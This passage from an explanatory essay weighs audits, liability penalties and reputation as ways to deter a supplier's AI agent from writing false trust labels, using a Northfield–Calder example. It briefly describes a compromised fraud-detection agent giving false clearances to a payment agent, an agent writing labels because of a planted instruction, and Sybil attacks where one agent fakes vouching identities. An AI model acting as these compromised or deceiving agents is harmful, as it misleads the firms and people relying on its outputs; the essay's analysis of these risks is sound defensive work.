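The gain from a false label can be large because other software acts on the label automatically. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of a risk catalogue for financial firms, describes a compromised fraud-detection agent that gives false clearances to a payment agent, which then lets fraudulent payments through. A false clearance is profitable because the payment agent relies on the clearance instead of checking again.

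### Audits

An audit raises the chance of detection. If Northfield repeated one in four of Calder's fatigue tests, chosen at random after Calder had sent the results, and repeating a test always exposed a false result, the necessary penalty would fall from $1 million to $200,000. Technical evidence such as Proof-Carrying Messages can raise the chance of detection more cheaply, but only for lies it can expose.

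Northfield would have to pay for the repeated tests, and in practice a repeat will miss some false results. If a repeat exposed only four in five false results, the chance of detection would be 20% and the penalty would have to exceed 250,000 dollars. Northfield could hire an outside auditor instead. If Calder chose and paid the auditor, the auditor might have a reason not to check thoroughly.

Audits are much weaker for confidentiality, because an auditor can repeat a fatigue test but not last month's conversations at Calder.

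### Liability

A contract can set the penalty, but to collect it Northfield must detect a false label and then prove its case. If Northfield detects 5% of false labels and can prove half of those cases, the chance that Calder pays is 2.5%, and the penalty has to exceed two million dollars. Li and Xia point out that the legal effect of evidence is a separate question from its authenticity, so even authentic evidence does not guarantee payment. Some courts will also refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

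A firm cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets. If a supplier has assets worth 300,000 dollars and a 5% chance of being penalised for a lie, even losing everything would cost it only 15,000 dollars on average, so no penalty will deter a lie that earns more than that. Insurance or a deposit held by a third party would make payment more certain, though insurance could weaken the deterrent if it covered deliberate lies.

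Large penalties also cost honest firms money. Suppose an honest supplier is wrong about 1% of its results. If each false label has a 5% chance of being detected and carries a penalty of one million dollars, each "trusted" label costs the supplier 500 dollars on average. It might sensibly mark everything "untrusted", and the buyer would lose the information it wanted. The contract could limit the penalty to deliberate or careless errors, but Northfield would then have to prove what Calder knew or failed to check.

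The penalty also has to fall on the right party. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that threats such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions. Northfield's contract should therefore make Calder responsible for the labels its agent writes, including those it writes because of a planted instruction, since Calder, unlike Northfield, can secure the agent.

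### Reputation

Calder might be honest because it fears losing future business, which deters in the same way as a fine. If dishonesty would gain Calder 50,000 dollars and has a 5% chance of being detected, this deterrent works only if Calder expects to lose more than one million dollars of future profit if caught. That is plausible for a firm with many regular customers, but less so for one that is about to leave the market or expects never to work with Northfield again.

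Reputation also depends on others finding out who supplied the information. FS-ISAC normally removes the name of the member that supplied a warning. This encourages firms to report embarrassing incidents, but other members can't learn which firms send unreliable information and have to trust FS-ISAC to keep track.

In open environments, a dishonest party can fake a reputation. The Australian summary describes a Sybil attack, in which one agent creates several identities that vouch for one another. Possible remedies include limiting each person to one basic identity, linking every agent to the person or firm behind it, and looking for suspicious patterns of behaviour. The systems that would support these remedies are not yet widely established.

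Northfield knows who Calder is, so false identities are a smaller problem in the joint bid. But a bid of 39 euros from Calder would not prove a leak, because Calder could have guessed well. Other firms would have only Northfield's accusation to go on, made against a rival that had just beaten it.
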